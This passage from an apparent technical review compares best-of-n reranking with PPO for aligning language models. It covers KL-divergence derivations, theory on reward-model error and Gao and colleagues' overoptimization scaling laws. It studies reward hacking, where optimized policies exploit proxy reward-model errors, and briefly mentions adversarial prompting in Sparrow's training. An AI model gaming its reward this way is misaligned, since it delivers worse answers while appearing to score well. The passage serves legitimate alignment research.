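The GopherCite paper offers two possible reasons for the weaker result on Natural Questions. Reinforcement learning may have made the samples less varied, and its training had used a higher proportion of ELI5 questions. On Natural Questions, reranking added 30 points to the supervised model but only 14 to the reinforcement learning model, while on ELI5 it added about 21 points to each. Lost variety alone should have reduced the reinforcement learning model's gain on both sets. A ceiling may also have contributed, since raters approved only 83.5% of the human reference answers on Natural Questions, leaving little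 room above a score of 75% or 80%.

GopherCite's ELI5 result appears to contradict WebGPT, which used questions from the same source and found almost no benefit from combining reinforcement learning with reranking. Much of the apparent contradiction comes from a difference in measures. WebGPT's figures are preferences, and Menick and colleagues also asked raters to choose between GopherCite's answers and popular Reddit answers. With 64 candidates each, the reranked reinforcement learning model won 42.9% of those comparisons and the reranked supervised model won 41.7%. By preference, the two were practically tied, as they were in WebGPT.

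An answer can also be supported by a quote and still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan, and raters marked the answer as plausible and supported. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of the reranked supervised model's answers plausible and supported but only 22.2% truthful and informative. A higher score in the table may therefore reflect better use of quotes without any gain in accuracy.

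Glaese and colleagues make the strongest case for combining the methods, which they describe as complementary because reranking takes a lot of compute each time the system answers, while reinforcement learning does so only during training. In their tests, reranking improved preference rates for the prompted, supervised and reinforcement learning models. Reinforcement learning with reranking over eight candidates did best of all the systems they tried, both on people's preferences and on resisting attempts to make it break rules. It broke the targeted rule in 8% of those attempts.

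The 78% and 76% in the table, by contrast, do not establish that the combination is better. Glaese and colleagues label the margins on these scores as 90% intervals, but the printed values match a single standard error. The real 90% margins are about 1.6 times as wide, or roughly 4.6 points for the reinforcement learning model and 3.7 for the supervised one. The scores also depend on when a system provided evidence. The model that was only prompted scored 70% without reranking, compared with 57% for the supervised model, but it provided evidence on a smaller share of the turns that needed it.

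Training helped Sparrow in ways that reranking couldn't, plausibly because Sparrow had to follow rules and reranking can only choose among the replies the model produces. Suppose a hostile user finds a question to which the model gives a rule-breaking reply 90% of the time. If the samples are independent, all eight candidates will break the rule 43% of the time, and even a perfect reward model will have nothing acceptable to choose. If training reduces the rate for single replies to 50%, all eight will fail only 0.4% of the time. Sparrow's training directly targeted such cases by including conversations in which people or another language model had tried to provoke bad replies.

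However, Sparrow is a poor test of the optimizer alone, because its reranking and reinforcement learning shared reward models but combined them into somewhat different objectives. The reranker multiplied a preference score by an average of the rule scores. Reinforcement learning added the two kinds of score after rescaling them, and included further rewards for valid and concise replies.

### A result in PPO's favor

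Of these 2022 comparisons, only the one by Bai and colleagues used PPO, and its result leans toward PPO. They trained a 52-billion-parameter model to behave as if it had seen a prompt full of helpful dialogues, then used it to test best-of-n with 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidates. People talked with two systems at once and chose the more helpful reply at each turn. They clearly favored larger n. The researchers estimated that the final PPO models performed "about as well or better" than best-of-64.

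The team calls this comparison very rough, with good reason. The best-of-n tests came from an earlier stage of the project and used a different starting model and different reward models. The final PPO models benefited from several more weeks of data collection, during which the team repeatedly trained new PPO models, gathered comparisons of their answers, and updated the reward model. The team already had about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons, over half of them involving best-of-n answers, and this process added about 22,000 more.

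PPO had an advantage in this comparison that it lacked in WebGPT, because the reward model was trained on many strong answers, including answers from PPO models. The result suggests that a single sample from a PPO model can compete with the best of 64 from a starting model. Bai and colleagues did not rerun best-of-64 with the final reward model, so it is unclear how much of PPO's performance came from PPO itself and how much from the newer data.

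## How far does best-of-n move from the starting model?

Researchers can calculate the KL divergence between best-of-n and the starting model from n alone, using a formula that Stiennon and colleagues gave without a derivation. Researchers therefore only have to measure the reward at each n to plot best-of-n beside PPO on a graph of reward against KL.

### The derivation

The calculation replaces each answer's reward with its quantile u, the share of the starting model's answers to the same prompt that score lower. An answer with u = 0.9 outscores 90% of them. Best-of-n still returns the same answer, because quantiles preserve the order of the scores. If no two answers tie, a random answer from the starting model is equally likely to have any quantile between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt or the reward model.

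The winner of n draws has a quantile below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile, n·uⁿ⁻¹. The starting model's density is 1 everywhere, so n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile u. With n = 4, answers at the very top become four times as likely, the median answer becomes half as likely, and an answer at u = 0.1 becomes 1/250 as likely.

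The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-n returns:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log u\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that the remaining integral equals −1/n.

The win rate over a single sample from the starting model is even simpler. An answer at quantile u outscores a fresh sample with probability u, so the win rate is the winner's average quantile:

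$$\int_0^1 u\cdot n u^{n-1}\,du = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

Counting gives the same result. Best-of-n uses n of n + 1 independent draws, and each draw is equally likely to score highest, so the highest-scoring draw is one of its n with probability n/(n + 1).

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate over one sample, as judged by the selecting reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
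| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 99.9% |

At large n, each doubling of n adds about 0.69 nats of divergence from the starting model. Moving as far as WebGPT's PPO model did, about 12 nats, would take roughly 440,000 samples per answer. Best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it was under the starting model, so its divergence can never exceed log n, while PPO has no such limit.

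### From 98.5% to 68%

WebGPT's labelers preferred best-of-64 to the starting model only 68% of the time, far below the 98.5% in the table. The table's win rates don't depend on how good the reward model is. If a program gave every possible answer a fixed random score, best-of-64 would still win 98.5% of comparisons by those scores, but people would prefer its answers about half the time.

Even a well-calibrated reward model would predict a human win rate much lower than n/(n+1), because that formula counts any lead in score as a certain win. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a one-point lead means only 73% of people prefer the higher-scoring answer. Suppose the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of 64 would then lead a fresh sample by about 1.2 points on average, for a predicted human win rate of about 75%. Errors in the reward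 model can lower the actual rate further, since selection favors answers whose scores are too high. WebGPT's 68% doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

### Why the formula is an upper bound

The derivation assumes that every answer has a different reward and that the rewards vary continuously. A real language model can give the same answer twice, and the duplicate doesn't add another option. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that log n − (n−1)/n is in general only an upper bound on the divergence, although many earlier papers had treated it as exact. They also prove that n/(n+1) is an upper bound on the win rate.

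On the quantile scale, an answer with probability p covers a band of width p. Best-of-n returns that answer with probability bⁿ − aⁿ, where a and b are the lower and upper edges of the band. The formula also counts the shift of probability from the bottom of the band toward the top, but this shift doesn't affect how often the answer is returned, because the whole band is one answer. Treating the band as a single answer can therefore only reduce the divergence.

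The formula can greatly overestimate the divergence. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. At n = 4 the true divergence is 0.46 nats, compared with 0.64 by the formula. At n = 64 it is 0.69 nats, compared with 3.17, and it never exceeds log 2. The win rate levels off at 75%, because half of the fresh samples tie with the better answer. The same numbers apply to long, varied answers if the reward is pass or fail and half of the answers pass.

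If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ nats. With δ at one in a million and n = 64, the error is at most 0.008 nats. A paragraph-length answer usually has a probability far below one in a million, because its probability is the product of a hundred or more token probabilities. The formula should therefore be accurate for most summaries and long answers at the values of n used in experiments.

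The formula is more likely to overstate the divergence when answers are short and factual. If the starting model gives the highest-scoring answer with probability ε, the true divergence levels off at log(1/ε) as n grows, while the formula keeps rising. Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B model on prompts that included "What is the capital of France?", using the model's own log-probability as the reward. On prompts with such predictable answers, the formula was already loose at n of about 20.

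Lowering the sampling temperature has a similar effect, because it concentrates probability on fewer answers. At temperature zero, best-of-64 is identical to the starting model, but the formula still gives 3.17 nats. The formula measures distance from the distribution that produced the samples. WebGPT sampled at a temperature of 0.8, so the 3.17 nats for its best-of-64 is the distance from the cloned model at that temperature. A PPO divergence measured from the model at temperature 1 has a different starting point.

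For cases where the formula is unreliable, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the starting model's probability, ε, of the answer selected:

$$\hat D = (1-\varepsilon)^n\Big(\log n + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon) - \tfrac{n-1}{n}\Big) + \big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}$$

A researcher averages this over many selected answers. For tiny ε the estimator agrees with the simple formula, and for large nε it approaches log(1/ε). In the two-answer example with n = 4, it gives 0.50 nats, much closer to the true 0.46 than the formula's 0.64. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimator's average is never too low. They have no proof, but the conjecture held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

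The simple formula can only overestimate the distance, so a graph that uses it places best-of-n too far to the right. If best-of-n still reaches a higher reward than PPO at the same plotted divergence, this error can't explain the difference.

### The distribution that KL-regularized training aims at

The PPO objective in the first section rewards high scores and charges β for each nat of divergence. If training could choose any distribution at all, the best one for each prompt would be

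$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is an exponentially tilted distribution, in which an answer's probability grows exponentially with its reward. To see why it is the best, one can rewrite the objective in terms of π*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$$

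Only the last term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. DPO has the same target if the Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences correctly. A real training run may end up some distance from π*, so theorems about the tilted distribution apply to PPO's target and may not hold for the trained model.

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, while the tilt also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose the starting model can give only the four basil answers from the first section, each a quarter of the time. The table shows how often each method returns each answer, as a percentage, with the original scores and with C's score raised from 1.9 to 3.9.

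| Method | A (score 0.4) | B (1.3) | C (1.9 or 3.9) | D (−0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-3, either score for C | 10.9 | 29.7 | 57.8 | 1.6 |
| Tilt with β = 1, C at 1.9 | 12.1 | 29.8 | 54.4 | 3.7 |
| Tilt with β = 1, C at 3.9 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 89.8 | 0.8 |

With the original scores, the two methods behave almost identically. Raising C's score makes the tilt return C nine times out of ten but doesn't affect best-of-3, because C already had the highest score. Best-of-3 is therefore much safer if the higher score is a mistake, though the tilt makes better use of the information if C really is that much better.

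### The cost of an 80% win rate

The best distribution depends on the goal. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) ask which policy has the highest win rate over the starting model at a given KL divergence. They prefer win rate to average reward because preference data can reveal the order of answers without fixing a numerical scale for the rewards.

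The win rate is the average quantile, so this is the same optimization problem as before with u in place of the reward. The solution is a tilt of the quantile, with density proportional to e^{cu}. Its win rate W and divergence D are

$$W = \frac{(c-1)e^{c}+1}{c\,(e^{c}-1)}, \qquad D = cW - \log\frac{e^{c}-1}{c}$$

A larger c means stronger selection. Setting c to about 4.80 produces an 80% win rate at a divergence of 0.617 nats. Best-of-4 reaches the same win rate at 0.636 nats, about 3% more. At 0.636 nats, the optimal policy would win 80.4% of the time. Gui and colleagues report that the difference in win rate at equal divergence is largest at n = 2, where it is less than one percentage point, and that it shrinks as n grows.

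The two distributions have slightly different shapes. At an 80% win rate, best-of-4 picks from the worse half of the starting model's answers 6.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the optimal tilt. The tilt makes up for this by picking from the best tenth 38% of the time, compared with 34% for best-of-4.

Selecting high-scoring answers does not by itself make a method near-optimal. Beirami and colleagues compared best-of-n with a rule that keeps sampling until an answer's score passes a fixed threshold. To win 80% of the time, the rule has to accept the top 40% of answers.

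| Way to reach an 80% win rate | KL divergence (nats) | Average samples per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal tilt | 0.617 | 1, if a trained model matched it exactly |
| Best-of-4 | 0.636 | 4 |
| First answer in the top 40% | 0.916 | 2.5 |

The threshold rule needs fewer samples than best-of-4 but moves almost 50% farther from the starting model. It favors all answers above the threshold equally, including those that barely pass.

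PPO can also increase divergence from the starting model without gaining reward, by shifting probability among answers with nearly equal scores. For example, if training makes one style of opening sentence more common, the divergence rises even if the style doesn't affect the reward model's scores. Best-of-n gives nearly equal weights to answers with nearly equal scores. This difference is a plausible reason for Stiennon and colleagues' finding that PPO had moved farther than best-of-n at the same average reward.

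A model with lower KL divergence from the starting model can still change substantially in features people notice. Gui and colleagues found large differences in answer length that estimated KL divergence did not reflect. They also point out that a trained model's divergence is hard to estimate from a limited number of samples, and that training that optimizes against the estimate may exploit its errors. Best-of-n avoids this problem because selection needs no such estimate.

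### Average reward and long answers

Gui and colleagues' theorem covers only win rates. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, instead compare best-of-n with the tilt that maximizes average reward. They prove that the two become alike as answers get longer, under two strong assumptions:

- the model picks each token independently of the others,
- the reward is the sum of a separate reward for each token.

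If the divergence budget grows in proportion to the length of the answer, at δ nats per token, then n = e^{mδ} for an answer of m tokens. As m grows, the divergence between best-of-n and the optimal tilt, divided by m, approaches zero. The total divergence could still grow, but more slowly than m.

Intuitively, a long answer's total reward depends on how often each token appears. A random answer with an unusually high total most likely contains slightly more of every well-rewarded token than usual, and the tilt changes the token frequencies in the same way. Best-of-n finds such answers because it selects the sample with the highest total.

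The required number of samples grows quickly. For a 500-token answer, 0.01 nats per token requires n of about 150, while 0.1 nats per token requires an infeasible e⁵⁰ samples.

Yang and colleagues also compared the two methods on random artificial distributions. With more than 1,000 possible outcomes, the divergence between them stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

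Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, relax the first assumption by proving the same result for models in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens, with a reward that adds up over neighboring stretches of text. This is closer to a real language model, but most reward models trained on human comparisons score the answer as a whole, and that score need not break down into local parts.

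They also work out when best-of-n and the tilt are exactly equal for a single output. The tilt multiplies probabilities by e^{r/β} and best-of-n multiplies them by a constant times uⁿ⁻¹, so the two agree only if

$$r = b + \beta(n-1)\log u$$

for some constant b. The rewards must have a ceiling at b, with most answers bunched below it and exponentially fewer at greater distances.

The methods can perform very differently under other reward distributions. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is brilliant and worth 1 point, and that the rest differ very slightly in quality but are all worth almost nothing. Best-of-64 returns a brilliant answer 6% of the time. A tilt that moves the same 3.17 nats from the starting model can return one 56% of the time, for about nine times the average reward. But best-of-64 has a higher win rate. It wins 98.5% of comparisons with the starting model, while this tilt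 wins only 78% because it returns an ordinary answer the other 44% of the time.

### When the reward model is wrong

The results so far assume that the selecting reward model's scores are correct. Two theoretical papers, both co-authored by Adam Block, examine what happens when the scores contain errors, and they reach apparently opposite conclusions about best-of-n.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study average true reward. They measure regret, the amount by which best-of-n falls short of some better policy π*. Their bound depends on

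- ε, the square root of the reward model's mean squared error on the starting model's answers,
- C, the average of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the answers that π* gives, which is large if π* relies on answers that the starting model rarely produces,
- R, the largest possible reward.

Apart from a constant factor, and once n is large enough relative to C, the regret is at most

$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

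The first part reflects the risk that none of the n samples is as good as what π* would give, and it falls as n grows. The second part reflects errors in the reward model. Best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely, so it can multiply the mean squared error by up to n and the typical error by up to √n.

Choosing n to balance the two parts gives a regret proportional to ε^{2/3}, up to a logarithmic factor. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case no choice of n does better, again up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below ¼√C·ε, and present an algorithm, *InferenceTimePessimism*, that comes within a constant factor of this limit. If ε is 0.001, ε^{2/3} is 0.01, so the regret of best-of-n could be about ten times that of *InferenceTimePessimism*, ignoring constants and logarithms.

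*InferenceTimePessimism* weights each answer in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, and gives no weight to answers that score below it. A separate setting controls how strongly the method favors high scores. In best-of-n, n determines both this and how many answers the program generates.

Best-of-n does better if, for some fixed number C, π* is never more than C times as likely as the starting model to give any answer. With n set to roughly C log(R/ε), which is about 7C when ε is 0.001 and R is 1, its regret is proportional to ε, up to the square root of a logarithm. Huang and colleagues expect C to be large in general, because a good policy may make a few rare answers much more common.

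Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, study win rate over the starting model instead. They measure the reward model's error, ε_pw, by how often it misorders two answers from the starting model, counting a mistaken tie as half an error. Doubling every score changes neither this error nor the answer best-of-n picks, but it can greatly change the mean squared error.

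They prove that the shortfall in win rate is at most, up to a constant,

$$n\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}} + \mathcal{E}_{M}(\pi^{*}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad M = \frac{n}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}})}$$

ℰ_M is the part of π*'s probability that exceeds M times the starting model's. It measures how much of π* is out of reach with about M samples. They also construct cases for any algorithm where the shortfall is at least a constant times the smallest possible value of M·ε_pw + ℰ_M. Best-of-n with the right n comes close to this limit, so they call it optimal.

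The paper describes the upper and lower bounds as matching up to constant factors in one place and up to a logarithmic factor in another. The theorems support only the second, weaker claim. The theorem as printed leaves two factors of log(1/ε_pw) between the bounds. The proof outline gives a bound without the logarithm in the first term, but that still leaves one factor. With an error of 1%, one factor is 4.6 and two multiply to 21. Best-of-n's shortfall in win rate therefore scales near-optimally, but a better algorithm could still have a noticeable advantage.

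The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different goals and different kinds of error. Once best-of-n returns answers from the top 2%, finding a still rarer and better answer can add at most two percentage points to the win rate, but it can add a great deal to the average reward. Sriraman and Block explain that the earlier paper's unfavorable cases depend on rare answers of this kind. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the two goals coincide, and both analyses find that best-of-n can be close to optimal. The earlier paper's method can be arbitrarily worse by win rate than a simpler alternative that Sriraman and Block propose, which picks at random from a fixed top fraction of the samples.

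Researchers choosing a baseline usually care about win rate, which favors the more positive result. But the guarantee is weak for reward models with realistic errors. If a reward model orders 10% of pairs wrongly, n·ε_pw reaches 1 at n = 10, even without the logarithm and the constant. A win rate can't fall short by more than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at n = 16 or 64. Both papers also compare best-of-n with ideal policies and other ways of selecting samples, not with PPO models.

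Both also agree that the reward model's errors eventually outweigh the benefit of more samples. The best n depends on the size of those errors and on how often the starting model produces good answers, and researchers know neither in advance. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know at what n the results start to get worse, especially for an individual prompt.

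## What happens when best-of-n and reinforcement learning are pushed too far?

Answers get better at first and then worse, because both methods eventually favor answers that the reward model overrates. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in quality for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning with PPO in the same setting, and fitted a formula to each.

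### A reward model in place of people

Finding the peak of such a curve with human judges is expensive because researchers need measurements at many strengths of optimization, and neighboring points differ so little that each one takes a large number of judgments. Gao and colleagues instead replace the human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treat its score, called the gold reward, as the truth, and train smaller reward models, called proxies, on its preferences, just as an ordinary reward model is trained on people's.

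The experiment had four steps:

1. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts, always preferring the one it scored higher.
2. The researchers trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for validation.
3. They optimized a supervised policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO.
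4. The gold model scored the resulting answers.

They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty, so only PPO's built-in limit on the size of each update slowed the policy's drift from its starting point.

One riddle from the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows how selection with a 12-million-parameter proxy can go wrong.

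| n | Answer selected | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

For a single question, the proxy score cannot fall as n grows, but the gold score jumps around and follows a smooth curve only when averaged over many questions. On one riddle, the gold model also scores "pothole" above "sponge", the usual answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out this kind of error, where the labels themselves differ from what people want.

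### The two laws

Gao and colleagues describe the average gold reward R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. They use the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. For best-of-n they found

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

and for reinforcement learning

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

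In both formulas, α sets the gain per unit of distance before damage is subtracted, and β sets how quickly the damage builds up. Both coefficients vary by method and by proxy. Gao and colleagues found these forms by trying several on their data, not by deriving them from theory.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so

$$d^{*} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^{*} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

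(One caption in the paper labels the maximum gold score α/2β, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, which gives

$$d^{*} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^{*} = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

Suppose, using invented values, that α is 0.80 and β is 0.20 for best-of-n, and that α is 0.42 and β is 0.15 for PPO. Best-of-n then peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, with a gold score of 0.80. PPO peaks at d = 6.05, or about 37 nats, with a gold score of 0.91.

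| KL divergence (nats) | n needed for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 4 | about 150 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 9 | about 22,000 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 16 | about 24 million | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 100 | out of reach | – | 0.75 |

Best-of-n is ahead at KL divergences of 1 and 4 nats, and PPO is ahead from 9 nats on. Best-of-n falls back to the starting model's score at four times the KL divergence at its peak. PPO does so at e² (about 7.4) times the divergence at its own peak. Both ratios hold for any positive coefficients.

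The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which fixes the slope but was substantially worse at predicting results at larger distances. They also tried a power of d, which needs an extra coefficient. It fitted best when the exponent was so small that the curve nearly matched the logarithm.

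### Testing the predictions

The researchers tested their best-of-n formula on data they had not used to choose it. They chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The new results followed the predicted curve. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the coefficients to the early part of each run and checked them against the later part. But they had already seen such data when they chose the reinforcement learning formula, so it has weaker support than the best-of-n formula.

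The coefficients also change smoothly with proxy size. For best-of-n, both α and β follow roughly logarithmic trends. For reinforcement learning, a single α fits every proxy size, so only β changes. A small change in β can have a large effect because β appears in an exponent. In the invented example, lowering PPO's β from 0.15 to 0.14 moves the peak from 37 to 55 nats and raises the best gold score from 0.91 to 1.03.

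More preference data helped too, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training for one pass over four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training for four passes over the same data instead of one did not change it.

A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from either method, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, so using the larger policy did not make the proxy easier to exploit. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

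### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variances. Selecting for a higher proxy score then still raises the gold score, on average by half as much as the proxy score.

The gold score falls only if the proxy's errors get worse among the answers it scores highest. Gao and colleagues expect this mostly when optimization leads to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps readers. On this interpretation, β mainly reflects how inaccurately the proxy scores unfamiliar answers, which fits the finding that β is smaller for larger proxies.

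Retraining the reward model on fresh answers should reduce that damage. Gao and colleagues calculate the benefit by assuming that the coefficients stay the same in each round and that the distances d from successive rounds add up. Splitting a distance d into k equal rounds then adds βd log k to the final gold score. In the invented example, two rounds in place of one would add 0.63 at PPO's original peak. They did not test this prediction, and it must fail at some point, because the predicted gain would grow without limit as rounds were added. It fits the good results that Bai and colleagues got from PPO by repeatedly updating the reward model.

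### Comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning

PPO needed a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and it also overoptimized at a much higher divergence. Best-of-n's divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each PPO update starts from the policy produced by the previous one, so without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of updates.

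Best-of-n and PPO look much more alike when gold score is plotted against proxy score. PPO starts with a larger gap between the two scores, so it needs a bigger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but it then peaks at a higher gold score than best-of-n does.

Gao and colleagues' results refine Stiennon and colleagues' brief remark that people rated best-of-n and PPO similarly at equal reward. With light optimization, best-of-n had a higher gold score than PPO at the same proxy score. When the strength of each method was chosen by gold score, PPO did better. To make that choice in practice, a developer must pay for human evaluations of several values of n and several PPO checkpoints. Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings and warn that other settings might show different trends. Their results looked similar in the WebGPT setting.

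"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" concludes that researchers should not use KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimized a policy. Some changes to a policy raise the divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold score, while others matter a great deal but barely raise it. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer half of the time on one prompt in a hundred, and training removes that answer without changing anything else. The divergence on those prompts is 0.69 nats, but the average over all prompts is only 0.007.

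KL divergence is still useful within a single method, and both laws depend on it. But a graph in which best-of-n lies above PPO at equal divergence doesn't show that best-of-n gives users better answers. As the previous section explained, best-of-n comes close to the highest win rate possible at its divergence, so almost any trained model will seem by comparison to diverge more than it needs to.

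The lack of a KL penalty does not seem to explain PPO's apparent wastefulness. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of different sizes, the proxy score at a given divergence rose, but the gold score did not measurably improve. The effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early. The researchers caution that this result may be especially sensitive to PPO's settings.

### Combining several reward models

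If separately trained reward models make different mistakes, an answer that fools one of them may not fool the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this idea with both best-of-n and PPO. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways:

- the mean,
- the lowest of the five scores,
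- the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance among the five.

For example, suppose four models score an answer 0.5 and the fifth scores it 5.0, while all five score another answer 1.2. The first answer has the higher mean, at 1.4, but the second wins under the two conservative rules. With a penalty of half the variance, the first answer scores −0.2 and the second still scores 1.2. The one faulty model therefore decides the outcome only under the mean.

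Coste and colleagues rebuilt the proxy-gold experiment with public models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a public toolkit for simulating research on human feedback. Because human labelers often disagree, they also ran a version in which 25% of the training labels were wrong.

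"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" tests best-of-n up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats, which required about 700 GPU-hours for 1,000 prompts. At that n, with 44-million-parameter proxy reward models, all three types of ensemble raised the final gold score over single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. (The abstract gives the larger figure as 70%.) The two conservative ensembles, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted, showed no overoptimization, but the mean ensemble did overoptimize when the labels were noisy.

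Under PPO, the conservative rules alone reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which significantly lowered the gold score. These results differ somewhat from those of Gao and colleagues, who found that a penalty had no more effect than stopping training early.

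The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the ensembles won against single reward models under the same optimizer, as judged by the gold model. Each range covers the three rules.

| Proxy size and labels | Best-of-12,500 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 44 million, clean | 54.9–57.2 | 58.1–60.2 |
| 44 million, noisy | 57.8–58.3 | 60.2–63.0 |
| 7 million, noisy | 57.7–61.3 | 50.8–59.0 |
| 1.3 billion, noisy | 71.2–73.8 | 56.2–63.1 |

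PPO ran for 3,000 steps, or 6,000 with the largest proxies. The table shows how much an ensemble adds to each optimizer, not whether best-of-n or PPO gives better answers. PPO gained slightly more from ensembles with the 44-million-parameter proxies, but best-of-n gained much more with the largest proxies.

When Coste and colleagues reproduced the earlier best-of-n curves, they used noisy labels because overoptimization was otherwise hard to see, even at n = 12,500. Extra samples therefore probably still help in best-of-16 or best-of-64 baselines with a reasonably good reward model, though a strongly biased reward model could cause problems sooner.

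Coste and colleagues' divergence figures also show the trouble with using KL as a common scale. For best-of-n, they used the formula in n. For PPO, they averaged half the square of the log-probability ratio between the trained and starting models, an estimate that can't be negative but is accurate only when the two models are close. If the log ratio were 10 for every answer, the true divergence would be 10 nats, but this estimate, applied to whole answers, would give 50. They note that the scales for the two methods differ.

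The two methods also failed in different ways. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the PPO model trained against a single reward model gave the right one and then kept repeating that it was a major hub. The best-of-12,500 answer was short and ended in a garbled remark about flights from San Francisco. The starting model rarely writes the same sentence over and over, so best-of-n seldom has such an answer to select. PPO's updates, however, can make such repetition common.

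### Mistakes that every reward model shares

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion about ensembles. They used real preference data for two of their three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and continuing helpful dialogues. The third task was summarizing news articles factually, and its reward came from a model trained to detect contradictions.

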